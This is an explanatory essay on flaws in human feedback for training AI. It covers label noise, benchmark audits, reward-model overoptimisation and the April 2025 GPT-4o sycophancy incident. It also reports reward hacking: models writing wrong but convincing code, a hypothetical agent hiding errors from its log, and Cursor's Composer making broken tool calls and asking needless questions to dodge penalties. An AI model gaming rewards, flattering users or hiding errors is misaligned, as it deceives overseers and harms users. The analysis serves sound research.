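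When people differ only in their preferences, majority voting removes their disagreement from the data. Suppose 12 of the 20 engineers prefer detailed log messages and 8 prefer short ones. If the firm keeps all 20 judgements, a reward model learns a mild preference for detailed messages, with a score gap of ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.4. If the firm keeps only the majority verdict for each comparison, detailed messages win every time, just as they would if all 20 engineers preferred them, and the best-fitting gap has no upper limit.

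Keeping the split does not fully solve the problem either, since a model that follows the average will still annoy the eight. If they all belong to the team that reads the logs during outages, that team could have its own line in the rules file. If the firm decides it needs one convention for everyone, somebody with authority over the code can choose it, and should record it as a choice so that nobody later mistakes it for a finding that short messages are wrong.

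### What noisy labels cost

Even if every disagreement were a slip, the slips would use up a lot of review time. Suppose a share p of careful judgements favours version A over version B, but reviewers flip a share e of all labels at random. The share of recorded labels that favour A is then p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e. Its distance from an even split is

(1 − 2e)(p − ½)

If reviewers flip a fraction e of their labels at random, the majority's margin over an even split is multiplied by 1 − 2e. For example, if 70% of careful judgements favour A and reviewers flip 20% of their labels, 62% of the recorded labels favour A, so the margin falls from 20 points to 12.

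Sampling error falls with the square root of the number of labels. To make up for a signal that is 0.6 times as strong, a firm needs about 1/0.6² = 2.8 times as many labels. In general, the multiplier is about 1/(1 − 2e)², where e is the label error rate.

| Share of labels flipped | Signal that remains | Labels needed to match 1,000 clean ones |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | About 1,600 |
| 20% | 0.6 | About 2,800 |
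| 30% | 0.4 | 6,250 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 25,000 |
| 50% | 0 | No number is enough |

If each label takes 24 minutes, 1,000 error-free labels take two and a half weeks of the hypothetical team's review capacity. Getting the same information takes about seven weeks if 20% of the labels are wrong, and almost sixteen if 30% are. Halving the error rate from 20% to 10% cuts the number of labels needed by more than 40%, so slower and more careful reviews can save time overall.

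A firm that does not know its error rate can estimate the multiplier from raw agreement. If two reviewers flip labels independently at the same rate, they agree on a share 1 − 2e(1 − e) of outputs, and a little algebra turns the multiplier into

1 / (2 × agreement − 1)

Applying this to the 70.8% agreement among the GDPval experts gives 2.4. The estimate treats every disagreement as a random error and ignores ties, so it only illustrates the scale of the problem. It also does not account for errors that reviewers share, which extra data cannot remove.

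Having several people judge each output also reduces noise. Three independent reviewers who are each right 80% of the time reach the right majority verdict with probability

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

Tripling the work cuts the error rate by almost half, from 20% to 10.4%. Whether that is worth it depends on how the firm will use the verdicts. If it is deciding whether to merge a particular change, reviewing other changes instead would not give the same benefit. The same goes for a problem in a test set, where a wrong answer would mislead the firm every time it ran the test.

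Training data are different, because a model can usually produce more outputs easily. The firm needs 2.8 times as many verdicts as it would without noise if one reviewer judges each output, and about 4.8 times as many if three do, although using three reduces the number of outputs needed. The firm therefore gets more from its reviewers if each of them judges a different output.

The gain to 89.6% also requires that reviewers make their mistakes independently. If all three misjudge the same 20% of changes, their majority is right 80% of the time, the same as one reviewer. If half of each reviewer's errors come from a gap in knowledge that all three share and the rest are independent, the majority is right about 87% of the time, and adding more reviewers with the same gap cannot raise it above 90%. Reviewers who read each other's comments before they decide, or who all start from the same AI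 summary, may share more errors.

### Problems that passed three screeners

SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark that METR's maintainers worked on, shows how much several reviewers can miss. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 developers with Python experience screened 1,699 problems from an older benchmark. Three developers independently rated each problem from 0 to 3 on how badly its description was underspecified and how likely its tests were to reject a valid solution.

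OpenAI discarded a problem if even one screener gave either aspect a 2 or a 3, or reported some other major fault, rather than taking a majority vote. This removed 68.3% of the problems, and OpenAI accepted that some of them were sound. The final benchmark consists of 500 problems that all three screeners passed.

In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 problems. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported. The audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5% the tests required details of one implementation, and in 18.8% they checked behaviour missing from the description. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

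One problem came from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the description, so a correct solution that used another name would fail. Another problem came from SymPy, a mathematics library. The original change fixed three bugs and the tests covered all three, but the description mentioned only one.

The 59.4% covers only the 138 problems that OpenAI audited, which its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. An unfair test is one reason a model fails, so these problems were likely to contain more faults than the other 362. If the auditors were right, about 82 of the 138 were faulty, which is at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems. Epoch AI had earlier been confident that the figure was between 5% and 10%, largely because three people had checked every problem.

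GPT-5.2 solved 31 of the problems that the auditors considered almost impossible, so a sceptic could question their verdicts too. OpenAI answers that the model had been trained on some of the solutions. While working on one Django problem, GPT-5.2 recalled from the project's release notes a parameter that the tests required but the description did not clearly specify. This explains one case well, but it does not show that the same is true of all 31.

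The original screeners could have gone wrong for several reasons. They were not necessarily experts in the projects, though they had time to study the code. To notice that a test is too narrow, a screener has to think of a valid solution that differs from the official one. By 2026 OpenAI knew which problems a strong model kept failing, so it knew better where to look. Some screeners may also have seen a fault but rated it 1, for minor, in which case they disagreed with the auditors more about the criteria than about the facts.

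It seems more likely that the three screeners tended to miss the same faults than that they made only independent mistakes. If their mistakes were independent, each screener would have had to miss roughly 40% or more of all faults for at least 16% of the surviving problems to be faulty.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. According to NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*, a later OpenAI audit found serious faults in about 30% of that benchmark's 731 public problems as well.

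## When feedback rewards what looks right

The screeners who let faulty problems into SWE-bench Verified seem to have missed many of the same faults. Shared mistakes can do only limited harm in a finished test set, because the number of faulty problems is fixed. They do more harm when a firm uses people's judgments to train a system or choose between versions of it, because the outputs that people wrongly approve then become more common.

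This happens in three steps:

1. People judge what they can see. A reviewer who does not know the payment service sees tidy code, clear comments and passing tests, and approves the retry.
2. The reward model learns to predict such verdicts. It has no other information about quality, so it gives tidy retries a high score too.
3. Training makes high-scoring outputs more common. Some score highly because they are good, and others because they have features that people overrate.

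An output's score can be written as

r = q + b

where q is its quality, as a fully informed expert with unlimited time would judge it, and b is the bias, the points people add or subtract for features that make the output no better. Random slips cancel out as verdicts accumulate, but a bias that most judges share does not.

Suppose the agent's attempts at the payment change come in three kinds:

| Attempt | How common | Quality (q) | Bias (b) | Score (r) |
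|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound: uses the queue | 60% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Obviously faulty: crashes | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Convincing but faulty: a tidy retry | 10% | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The retry scores half a point more than the sound version, which in the Bradley-Terry model means that 62% of judges prefer it.

The simplest way to use a reward model is *best-of-n* selection, in which the agent writes n versions and the firm keeps the one with the highest score. The firm gets a sound version only if at least one of the n is sound and none is a convincing retry, which has probability 0.9ⁿ − 0.3ⁿ.

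| Versions written (n) | Kept version is sound | Kept version is a convincing retry | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 10% | 0.75 |
| 2 | 72% | 19% | 1.01 |
| 4 | 65% | 34% | 1.16 |
| 8 | 43% | 57% | 1.28 |
| 16 | 19% | 81% | 1.41 |
| 32 | 3% | 97% | 1.48 |

Choosing the higher-scoring of two versions improves quality because it removes many that crash. With more versions, the score keeps rising but quality falls. With 32, the firm almost always keeps code that can charge customers twice.

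The bias causes this harm only because it is large enough to rank the tidy retry above the sound version. If judges gave the tidy retry a bonus of 0.5 instead of 1.5, the sound version would score higher, and the best of four would be sound 97% of the time.

Expert judges can correct the ranking if they supply enough of the verdicts. If engineers who know the payment service always prefer the sound version, while 62% of everyone else's verdicts favour the retry, the experts have to supply about 20% of the verdicts on such pairs before the sound version comes out ahead. Only two of the invented team's 20 engineers know the service, so assigning the comparisons at random would send only 10% to an expert.

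A firm that never trains a model can make the same mistake. If it tries 32 versions of a prompt and keeps the one whose outputs most often get approval from busy reviewers, it is also choosing the best of 32 by a biased score.

### Over-optimising a reward model

Even if people's verdicts were perfect, a reward model would imitate them imperfectly, and training can exploit the difference. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this without human judges. They treated the scores of one reward model, the gold model, as the truth. They trained other reward models, the proxies, on its verdicts, then optimised a language model against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

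As optimisation went on, the proxy's score kept climbing, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. To measure how far optimisation had gone, the researchers used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero if the optimised model behaves exactly like the original and grows as the model favours outputs that the original would rarely have produced. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the fitted formulas for the gain in gold score are

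best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

Here α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how quickly over-optimisation reduces that gain. Both are fitted to the data and differ between the two methods.

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, or a KL divergence of d² = 4. For best-of-n, the divergence is about ln n − (n − 1)/n, so reaching the peak means choosing from roughly 150 outputs. Choosing from six would give about three-quarters of the maximum gain.

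A common remedy is to subtract from the reward a penalty that grows with the KL divergence. In the reinforcement learning experiments of Gao and colleagues, the penalty raised the proxy's score at a given divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score. Stopping near the peak would work, but a firm can find the peak only with a measure of quality that does not come from the reward model. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*, which accompanies Lambert's textbook, describes runs that seem healthy because the training reward climbs, while scores on separate evaluations peak and then decline. A firm that tests the model on expert-checked tasks at intervals can keep the version from before the decline.

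Another possibility is to train several reward models and combine their scores, as *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) suggests. An output that exploits a weakness in one model gets less benefit from it if the other models do not share that weakness. Combining scores cannot remove a bias in the human verdicts, though, because all the models learn it.

More preference data help too, but with steeply diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with newer models, up to 300,000 comparisons, and a gold model with 70 billion weights. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the firm allows, the achievable gain in quality is roughly proportional to

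√min(K, ln M)

The firm could gain by optimising further when K is smaller than ln M, but when ln M is smaller, further optimisation gains nothing and risks harm. This form accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the experiments and fitted better than the alternatives the researchers tried.

Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles ln M and so raises the limit on quality by only 41%. At 24 minutes each, a million comparisons would take the invented team 48 years. (The calculation leaves out a factor for how well comparisons on one task carry over to another.)

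Both studies used a model as the judge, so they show how badly a reward model can imitate its judges but don't measure how often the judges are wrong. More verdicts from the same people would also make the reward model better at reproducing their mistakes.

Leaving out the reward model does not solve the problem. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model directly on the comparisons. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, quality under DPO and related methods declines in a similar way as the model moves further from the original.

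### Length and a confident tone

Over-optimisation is known to produce long, confident-sounding answers that score well without being more helpful, as *RLHF Book* describes. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier studies in which people approved flawed answers because the answers were assertive or long. It also cites a model that learned to write longer but worse answers when trained on upvotes from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites.

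Suppose judges add 0.2 points for every 100 words. An answer 300 words longer than an equally good one then gets 0.6 extra points, and 65% of judges prefer it. Even if the longer answer is half a point worse in quality, it still wins slightly more than half the time.

A fixed penalty for length would create a new bias, because some answers need to be long. A firm could instead measure the preference for length by asking people to compare an answer with a padded version that has the same content. Any preference for the padded version is bias, and the firm can subtract that amount from the score. The same method works for tone, using confident and hedged versions of the same wrong answer.

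*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* treats length, agreement with the user and made-up reasoning as complementary ways to raise a score. A longer answer can contain more invented evidence, and users have less reason to check an answer that repeats their own opinion.

For code, a neat appearance may matter more than length, if Agarwal and colleagues are right that it makes reviewers less vigilant.

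### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to say what pleases the user rather than what is accurate. The best-known case involved GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which some 500 million people used each week at the time. OpenAI rolled out an update to the model on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

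OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It gave more detail on 2 May 2025 in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The GPT‑4o update had combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory and user feedback, and an added reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

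OpenAI had checked the update in several ways before the launch:

| Check | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Thumbs, preferences between answers and patterns of use | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Expert testers | How the model felt in long hands-on sessions | Some felt that its behaviour was "slightly off" |
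| Test for sycophancy | Nothing, because the launch process had no such test | None |

The testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI went ahead because users in the trial had responded well, but later called this the wrong decision.

The trial was poorly suited to finding the problem because it measured much the same thing as the new reward, which was whether people liked the answers. If training increases b, a test that measures q + b will show an improvement.

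By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the instructions given to ChatGPT before every conversation), which it says removed much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

In its first account, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, to steer the model away from sycophancy in training and in its system prompt, and to let more users test updates before release. In its second, it said it would also add tests for sycophancy to the launch process and let bad behaviour block a launch even when user trials looked good. It would give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes invite volunteers to try a model early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

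Restoring the old version clearly worked, but neither account could show whether the new procedures would catch the next such problem. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down data probably contributed to the problem, but OpenAI published no comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without them, so this has not been established. The expert testers were right this time, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how often they have had similar doubts about updates that turned out to be harmless.

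### When training makes a model more agreeable

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on a reward model increases agreement with a user's false belief. In the ideal case, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(s·r), where r is the answer's score and s is the strength of optimisation, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

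Suppose a user wrongly believes that retrying a payment is always safe. Before training, the model agrees with her 20% of the time. If every answer that agrees scores half a point more than every answer that corrects her, training changes the rate of agreement as follows:

| Strength of optimisation (s) | Agreement with the false belief |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 2 | 40% |
| 4 | 65% |
| 8 | 93% |

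If the corrections scored half a point more instead, a strength of 4 would reduce agreement to about 3%. Optimisation can therefore make a model more or less sycophantic, depending on which kind of answer the reward model scores higher. Under this formula, a model that never agreed with the false belief would not start to, because the formula multiplies its original probability of agreeing, which is zero.

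The difference between a reward model's scores for agreeing and correcting answers comes from people's choices between the two. For each pair of answers, Shapira and colleagues take the logarithm of the odds that people prefer the agreeing one, then average over the pairs. A few strong preferences can therefore outweigh many weak ones. Suppose there are ten equally common pairs. In nine of them, 60% of people prefer the agreeing answer, but in the tenth, 99% prefer the correction because the agreeing answer is plainly dangerous. The average log-odds is about −0.1, so a reward model that fits these preferences exactly scores corrections slightly higher on average, even though most choices favour agreement.

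The researchers tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Best-of-n selection made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the rest, which matches the theory.

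Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting just enough from the score of agreeing answers to prevent any increase in sycophancy. In the payment example, the right penalty is 0.5, which keeps agreement at 20%. They prove that this correction changes the trained model as little as possible, but they do not test it in training. They cite a 2024 experiment in which a simpler penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-n selection. Both versions need a reliable way to detect agreement, and strong optimisation may produce agreeing answers that go undetected.

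The researchers also suspect, but have not tested, that the bias is stronger when the person who asked the question rates the answer, because she may believe the misconception in her question. If they are right, the engineer who asked an agent for a retry is a poor choice to rate the result. Having a colleague rate it would take little more effort, and a firm could try both for a while and compare the ratings with those of someone who knows the service.

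Preference training does not explain all sycophancy. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of openly available models at different stages of training and found two kinds of sycophancy with different origins. One kind appeared even in models that had only learned to predict text. When a question contained a wrong suggestion, these models shifted their answers towards it, and shifted them further when the suggestion was attributed to a professor than to an unreliable stranger.

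The tendency to abandon correct answers when challenged appeared later in training. Each model answered a multiple-choice question and was then told, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Models trained only to predict text mostly kept their correct answers. The released models abandoned more than half of their lowest-confidence correct answers and between 6% and 52% of their highest-confidence ones.

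Suggesting a wrong answer was even more effective. When the user said "I think the answer is B" before the model answered, the trained models followed the suggestion on 12% to 52% of the questions they would otherwise have got right. When the user said it afterwards, the models followed it on 61% to 100%.

This habit was already present after supervised fine-tuning, the imitation stage that comes before any reward model. Later preference training increased it in the OLMo-2 models and reduced it in the Tülu-3 models. These results would fit Shapira's theory if OLMo-2's preference data favoured the habit and Tülu-3's disfavoured it, but neither study checked this.

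A model that rarely changes its answers does not necessarily weigh objections well. Yao and colleagues separate how strongly a suggestion pushes a model from how large a lead its own answer had. A push of 2 overturns a lead of 1 but not a lead of 5. Training usually increased the lead, which protects right answers from bad suggestions but also makes wrong answers harder to correct.

The main tests used models with 7 or 8 billion weights and measured only which letter the model chose, without any reasoning beforehand. They do not measure how the strongest current models respond to a code review. Still, a reviewer should not treat an agent's compliance as confirmation. If she does not know the payment service and tells an agent to replace the queue with a retry, its ready compliance is no evidence that she was right.

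### Wrong programs that became more convincing

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes a model's mistakes harder for people to spot. In the programming part of their study, ten students with Python experience judged solutions to algorithmic problems. They had ten minutes for each one and could write and run their own tests.

The researchers had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they imitated the way people checked programs. In a pilot, people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The researchers therefore rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two simplest tests for a problem. This reward's correlation with people's verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between different people's verdicts (0.63).

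After training, the share of programs that people approved rose by 14.3 percentage points, while the share that were correct barely changed. On problems the model got wrong both before and after training, people approved 47.9% of its programs, up from 29.6%. The trained model's wrong programs had fewer functions and more complicated logic, which made them harder to read, so people relied more on tests, and the programs often passed every test they wrote.

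The judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds on average, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless. But nobody had more than ten minutes, so the study does not show whether half an hour would have been enough. It also did not compare judges of different ability.

Checking the real outcome worked much better. When the researchers rewarded programs for passing the full set of tests, about 34 per problem, the model wrote more correct programs, and its wrong ones misled people far less often. A detector that reads a model's internal activity did little better than guessing here, although it had been almost perfect at spotting faulty code from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write it.

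The evidence from the study's other half, in which people had three minutes to judge answers about long stories, has held up less well. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward model was not given the stories, so it could score an argument only on whether it sounded plausible. The language model received extracts so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were impossible to answer from them.

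Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the two story experiments with a newer model, the full stories and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it stayed around 50%. When they shortened the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The original result therefore depended on details of the set-up.

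Wen's team replied that they had left the information out deliberately, because real judges often cannot read a long document in the time they have. That reasonably describes many reviewers, but the paper presented its set-up as ordinary RLHF without mentioning these limits.

The programming result has been challenged less, mainly because nobody has rerun it. Chandna and colleagues found that about a third of the programming problems were also cut short, and that the model's answers had a tight length limit, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. They did not repeat the tests with human judges for either task, and they accept that rewarding approval can in principle teach a model to mislead. The models date from 2023 and the judges were students working on puzzles, so the rise from 29.6% to 47.9% can't be used to predict what would happen in a firm today. The study is better evidence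 that rewarding a model for passing two easy tests teaches it to write programs that pass such tests.

### When the judge sees only part of the work

A coding agent may run hundreds of commands before a reviewer sees a short summary. If two runs look identical to her but one of them failed, she has to give both the same score. A reward model trained on her scores cannot learn the difference, however many scores she gives.

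Suppose an agent has to move the web shop's orders to a new database, and the reviewer sees only the log. The agent could work in three ways:

| Way of working | All orders arrive | Log shows no errors |
|---|---|---|
| Moves the orders and reports any errors | 80% | 80% |
| Checks the data carefully before moving it | 90% | 90% |
| Moves the orders and hides any errors | 80% | 100% |

A reviewer who rewards clean logs gives the highest average score to the agent that hides its errors. The agent need not intend to deceive her. If it sometimes silences error messages for harmless reasons, such as keeping the log short, training on her scores will make it do so more often.

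A reviewer might learn to distrust clean logs, but this can cause a different problem. An agent could then earn higher marks by printing a confirmation for every order, even if the confirmations slow the job down and prove nothing. The reviewer would be rewarding a display of care, and an agent that did the same work without the confirmations would look worse.

The best remedy is to check something the agent does not control. An engineer could count the orders in both databases and add up their value. Matching totals would not prove that every order arrived intact, but the check would reveal a run that lost 500 orders. A structural engineer has no equally easy check, since she cannot load a bridge to failure to test the calculation behind an AI-drafted report.

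Chandna and colleagues got higher accuracy with full stories, which gives some support for showing judges more. However, they restored the text to both the reward model and the language model, so the gain could have come from either. A clearer test would give an agent full access to its task in every run, vary only how much of its work the judges see, and count the failures the judges miss after training.

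## When feedback data come from the wrong people or signals

Feedback from judges who see and understand all of an agent's work can still mislead a firm if those judges differ from the people who give no feedback. Feedback has *selection bias* when the users who respond are not representative of all users, or the outputs they respond to are not representative of all outputs.

Suppose 10,000 users each get one answer from a firm's assistant and can mark it with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A quarter of them are dissatisfied, and dissatisfied users are five times as likely to leave a rating:

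| | Users | Share who rate | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 7,500 | 1% | 75 |
| Dissatisfied | 2,500 | 5% | 125 |
| Total | 10,000 | 2% | 200 |

Of the 200 ratings, 125 are negative, so the measured failure rate is 62.5%, although the true rate is 25%. Collecting ratings in the same way from a hundred times as many users would shrink the margin of error from about 7 percentage points to 0.7, but the estimate would still be centred on 62.5%.

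The firm can correct the figure by weighting each rating by the number of users it represents. A dissatisfied rater stands for 1/0.05 = 20 users and a satisfied one for 1/0.01 = 100. The weighted totals are 125 × 20 = 2,500 dissatisfied users and 75 × 100 = 7,500 satisfied ones, which gives the correct 25%. In general, if m is the measured failure rate and dissatisfied users are k times as likely to rate, the true rate is

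m / (m + k(1 − m))

The result depends heavily on k. If the firm assumed that k was 3, it would get 36%, and if it assumed 10, 14%. To measure k, it has to hear from people who normally stay silent, for example by choosing 200 users at random and following up until nearly all have responded. Those responses alone would give the failure rate to within about 6 points, but knowing k lets the firm keep using the free ratings in later months, as long as k does not change. If a more prominent thumbs-up button lowered k from 5 to 3, the measured failure rate would fall from 62.5% to 50% without any change in the AI's answers.

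Weighting also cannot correct for faults that users fail to notice, because a satisfied user's rating counts as a success at any weight.

How useful praise is as feedback depends on who is using the system and why. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied two large collections of chatbot conversations. In LMSYS, which comes from a site where people compare models, the prompts that led to praise were of lower quality than randomly chosen ones. Many came from users who were trying to get a model to break its safety rules and praised it when it did. In WildChat, where people mostly used a chatbot for everyday tasks, the prompts that led to praise had the highest average quality.

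### Acceptance, deletion and silence

Implicit feedback largely avoids the low response rate, because everybody who uses a system leaves some trace of behaviour. But the same behaviour can have opposite causes:

| What the user does | If the output was good | If the output was bad |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts a suggestion | She keeps the code | She deletes it an hour later |
| Deletes the code | The requirement changed | The code was wrong |
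| Says nothing more | She has what she needed | She gave up and did the work herself |
| Repeats the request | She wants a second version | The first answer missed the point |

Suppose again that 25% of answers fail. Half of the users with a failed answer complain and the other half give up silently, while 90% of satisfied users also say nothing. Silence then follows 80% of all answers, and a firm that treated it as approval would wrongly count about 16% of those answers as successes.

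Written replies are easier to interpret, but a model can miss much of the feedback in them. Liu and colleagues marked feedback in whole conversations by hand and then asked GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, to find it. The model found 36% of the feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged were feedback. Newer models may do better.

Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, has described how it trains models on its users' behaviour. All the figures it gives are self-reported. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains the training of Tab, a model that suggests a developer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

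0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Training therefore encourages the model to show a suggestion only when users would accept it more than a quarter of the time. Cursor reported that the new model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Developers had fewer unwanted interruptions, which they may well value, but the figures do not show that Tab contributed more code or that people kept what they accepted.

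In March 2026 Cursor described a similar method for Composer, its coding agent. According to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, the company turns users' responses into rewards, updates the model, tests it and can release a new version as often as every five hours. Cursor compared versions on live users and reported these changes:

| Measure | Self-reported change |
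|---|---|
| The agent's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Response delay | −10.3% |

Measuring whether an edit stays in the code is better than measuring whether someone accepted it, because it accounts for later deletions. But Cursor did not publish sample sizes or margins of error, or say how long an edit had to last to count as kept.

The training also produced two unwanted behaviours, one of them caused by selection bias in the training data. Composer uses tools to read files and run commands, and Cursor at first discarded any training example in which the agent called a tool incorrectly. Composer then learned to make broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those attempts never received a negative reward. Cursor removed the bias by counting broken calls as failures.

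Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it could not lose points for code it did not write. If a good edit earned 1 point and a bad one lost 1 (invented values), an edit with a 40% chance of being good would score −0.2 on average, while a question would score 0. Cursor noticed through monitoring that Composer was editing less, and changed the reward.

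Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are less likely to work in live use than in simulation, because real users object when they don't get what they want. This is plausible for needless questions, which annoy people immediately, but much less so for hidden faults such as the payment retry.

### A dispute about feedback in conversations

Researchers disagree about how useful complaints in ordinary conversations are for improving a model. Liu and colleagues took conversations in which users had complained and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the answers, with or without the complaint as input. They trained two small models on the rewrites. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions, models trained on the rewrites that used the complaints did better than those trained on the other rewrites in three of four comparisons and about the same in the fourth. On WildBench, whose questions are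 longer and harder, they did worse in all four.

Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench's requests may already be clear, so a model that has learned to guess what users want but haven't said follows those requests less closely. They conclude that feedback from conversations is a noisy training signal.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, blame the evaluation instead. They took answers to 500 hard questions, mostly about software, mathematics and logic, and planted four types of error in them. In one example, they removed the condition from a database command meant to delete inactive accounts, so that it would delete every account. One of two models then revised each answer, with or without a simulated user's comment explaining the fix. The researchers repeated the comparison on 1,000 real complaints from public chat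 logs.

An AI judge that saw the feedback checked whether each revision had dealt with it. The judge also compared the two revisions without seeing the feedback and chose the better one or called a tie.

| Errors | Model that revised | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge preferred the version without | Judge preferred the version with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | Larger | 86% | 96% | 38% | 27% |
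| Planted | Smaller | 49% | 81% | 34% | 51% |
| Real complaints | Larger | 70% | 89% | 55% | 33% |
| Real complaints | Smaller | 26% | 53% | 52% | 35% |

(For the smaller model on planted errors, the paper's text gives 43% and 78% instead.) Feedback led to more fixes in every row, but the advantage reversed in three of the four when the judge compared the revisions directly.

The judge could reasonably prefer the version written without feedback if both versions had fixed the error, so Don-Yehiya and colleagues looked only at cases where just the version written with feedback had fixed it. For planted errors, the judge chose the fixed version 55% of the time when the larger model had written both versions and 81% when the smaller model had. For real complaints, the figures were 34% for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one.

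A model seems to judge revisions less accurately when it has trouble fixing the errors itself. When the larger model judged the smaller model's revisions, it chose the fixed version 88% of the time for errors it had fixed unaided, but 72% of the time for errors it had fixed only with feedback.

The paper's title overstates these results. A judge that is right 72% of the time detects a good deal, and the larger model fixed most planted errors without help. Also unsurprisingly, a model fixes more errors when told the answer. When the simulated user said only that something was wrong, the share of errors fixed rose by about 3 percentage points for the larger model and 10 for the smaller.

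The results on real complaints are even less certain, because the automated check of whether a revision had dealt with the feedback agreed well with human labels on planted errors (kappa 0.81) but poorly on real complaints (0.24). Some of the judge's apparent mistakes may therefore be errors in the check.

One of Liu's own results partly supports the criticism. A reward model compared rewrites that used the complaint with rewrites that did not. It preferred the rewrite that used the complaint 19% of the time when given only the user's original question, and 48% when also given the complaint. An evaluator without information about what the user wanted can evidently undervalue a rewrite that provides it, although the reward model found no overall advantage even when given the complaint.

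Don-Yehiya and colleagues revised individual answers but did not train a model, so their findings do not overturn Liu's training results. To settle the question, researchers would have to train models on both sets of rewrites and have experts grade the models on the points users complained about.

An engineering firm could have the same problem with its own corrections. If an AI judge that lacks information about the payment service compares the agent's work before and after a correction, it may rate the tidy retry higher. The firm may then conclude that its expert's feedback was useless, even though the payment task in its test set would show the improvement.

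### "Human" labels written by AI

Firms also buy judgements from online workers, some of whom have a model do the work. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (June 2023) estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers it studied on Amazon's Mechanical Turk had used a language model to summarise medical abstracts. A month later, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) estimated that about a third of 168 workers on Prolific, a platform for research participants, had done the same when summarising text. Summarising is tedious for people and easy for models, so these estimates probably overstate AI use in simpler tasks.

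Newer figures on suspected AI use differ widely between platforms. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a survey about drones in July and August 2025 and flagged participants who pasted text in suspicious ways or admitted to using AI. These made up 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk. Each group had only about 50 people, and the researchers could not confirm who had used AI. On Mechanical Turk, 41% of participants also had closely related internet addresses, which may mean that some accounts were coordinated.

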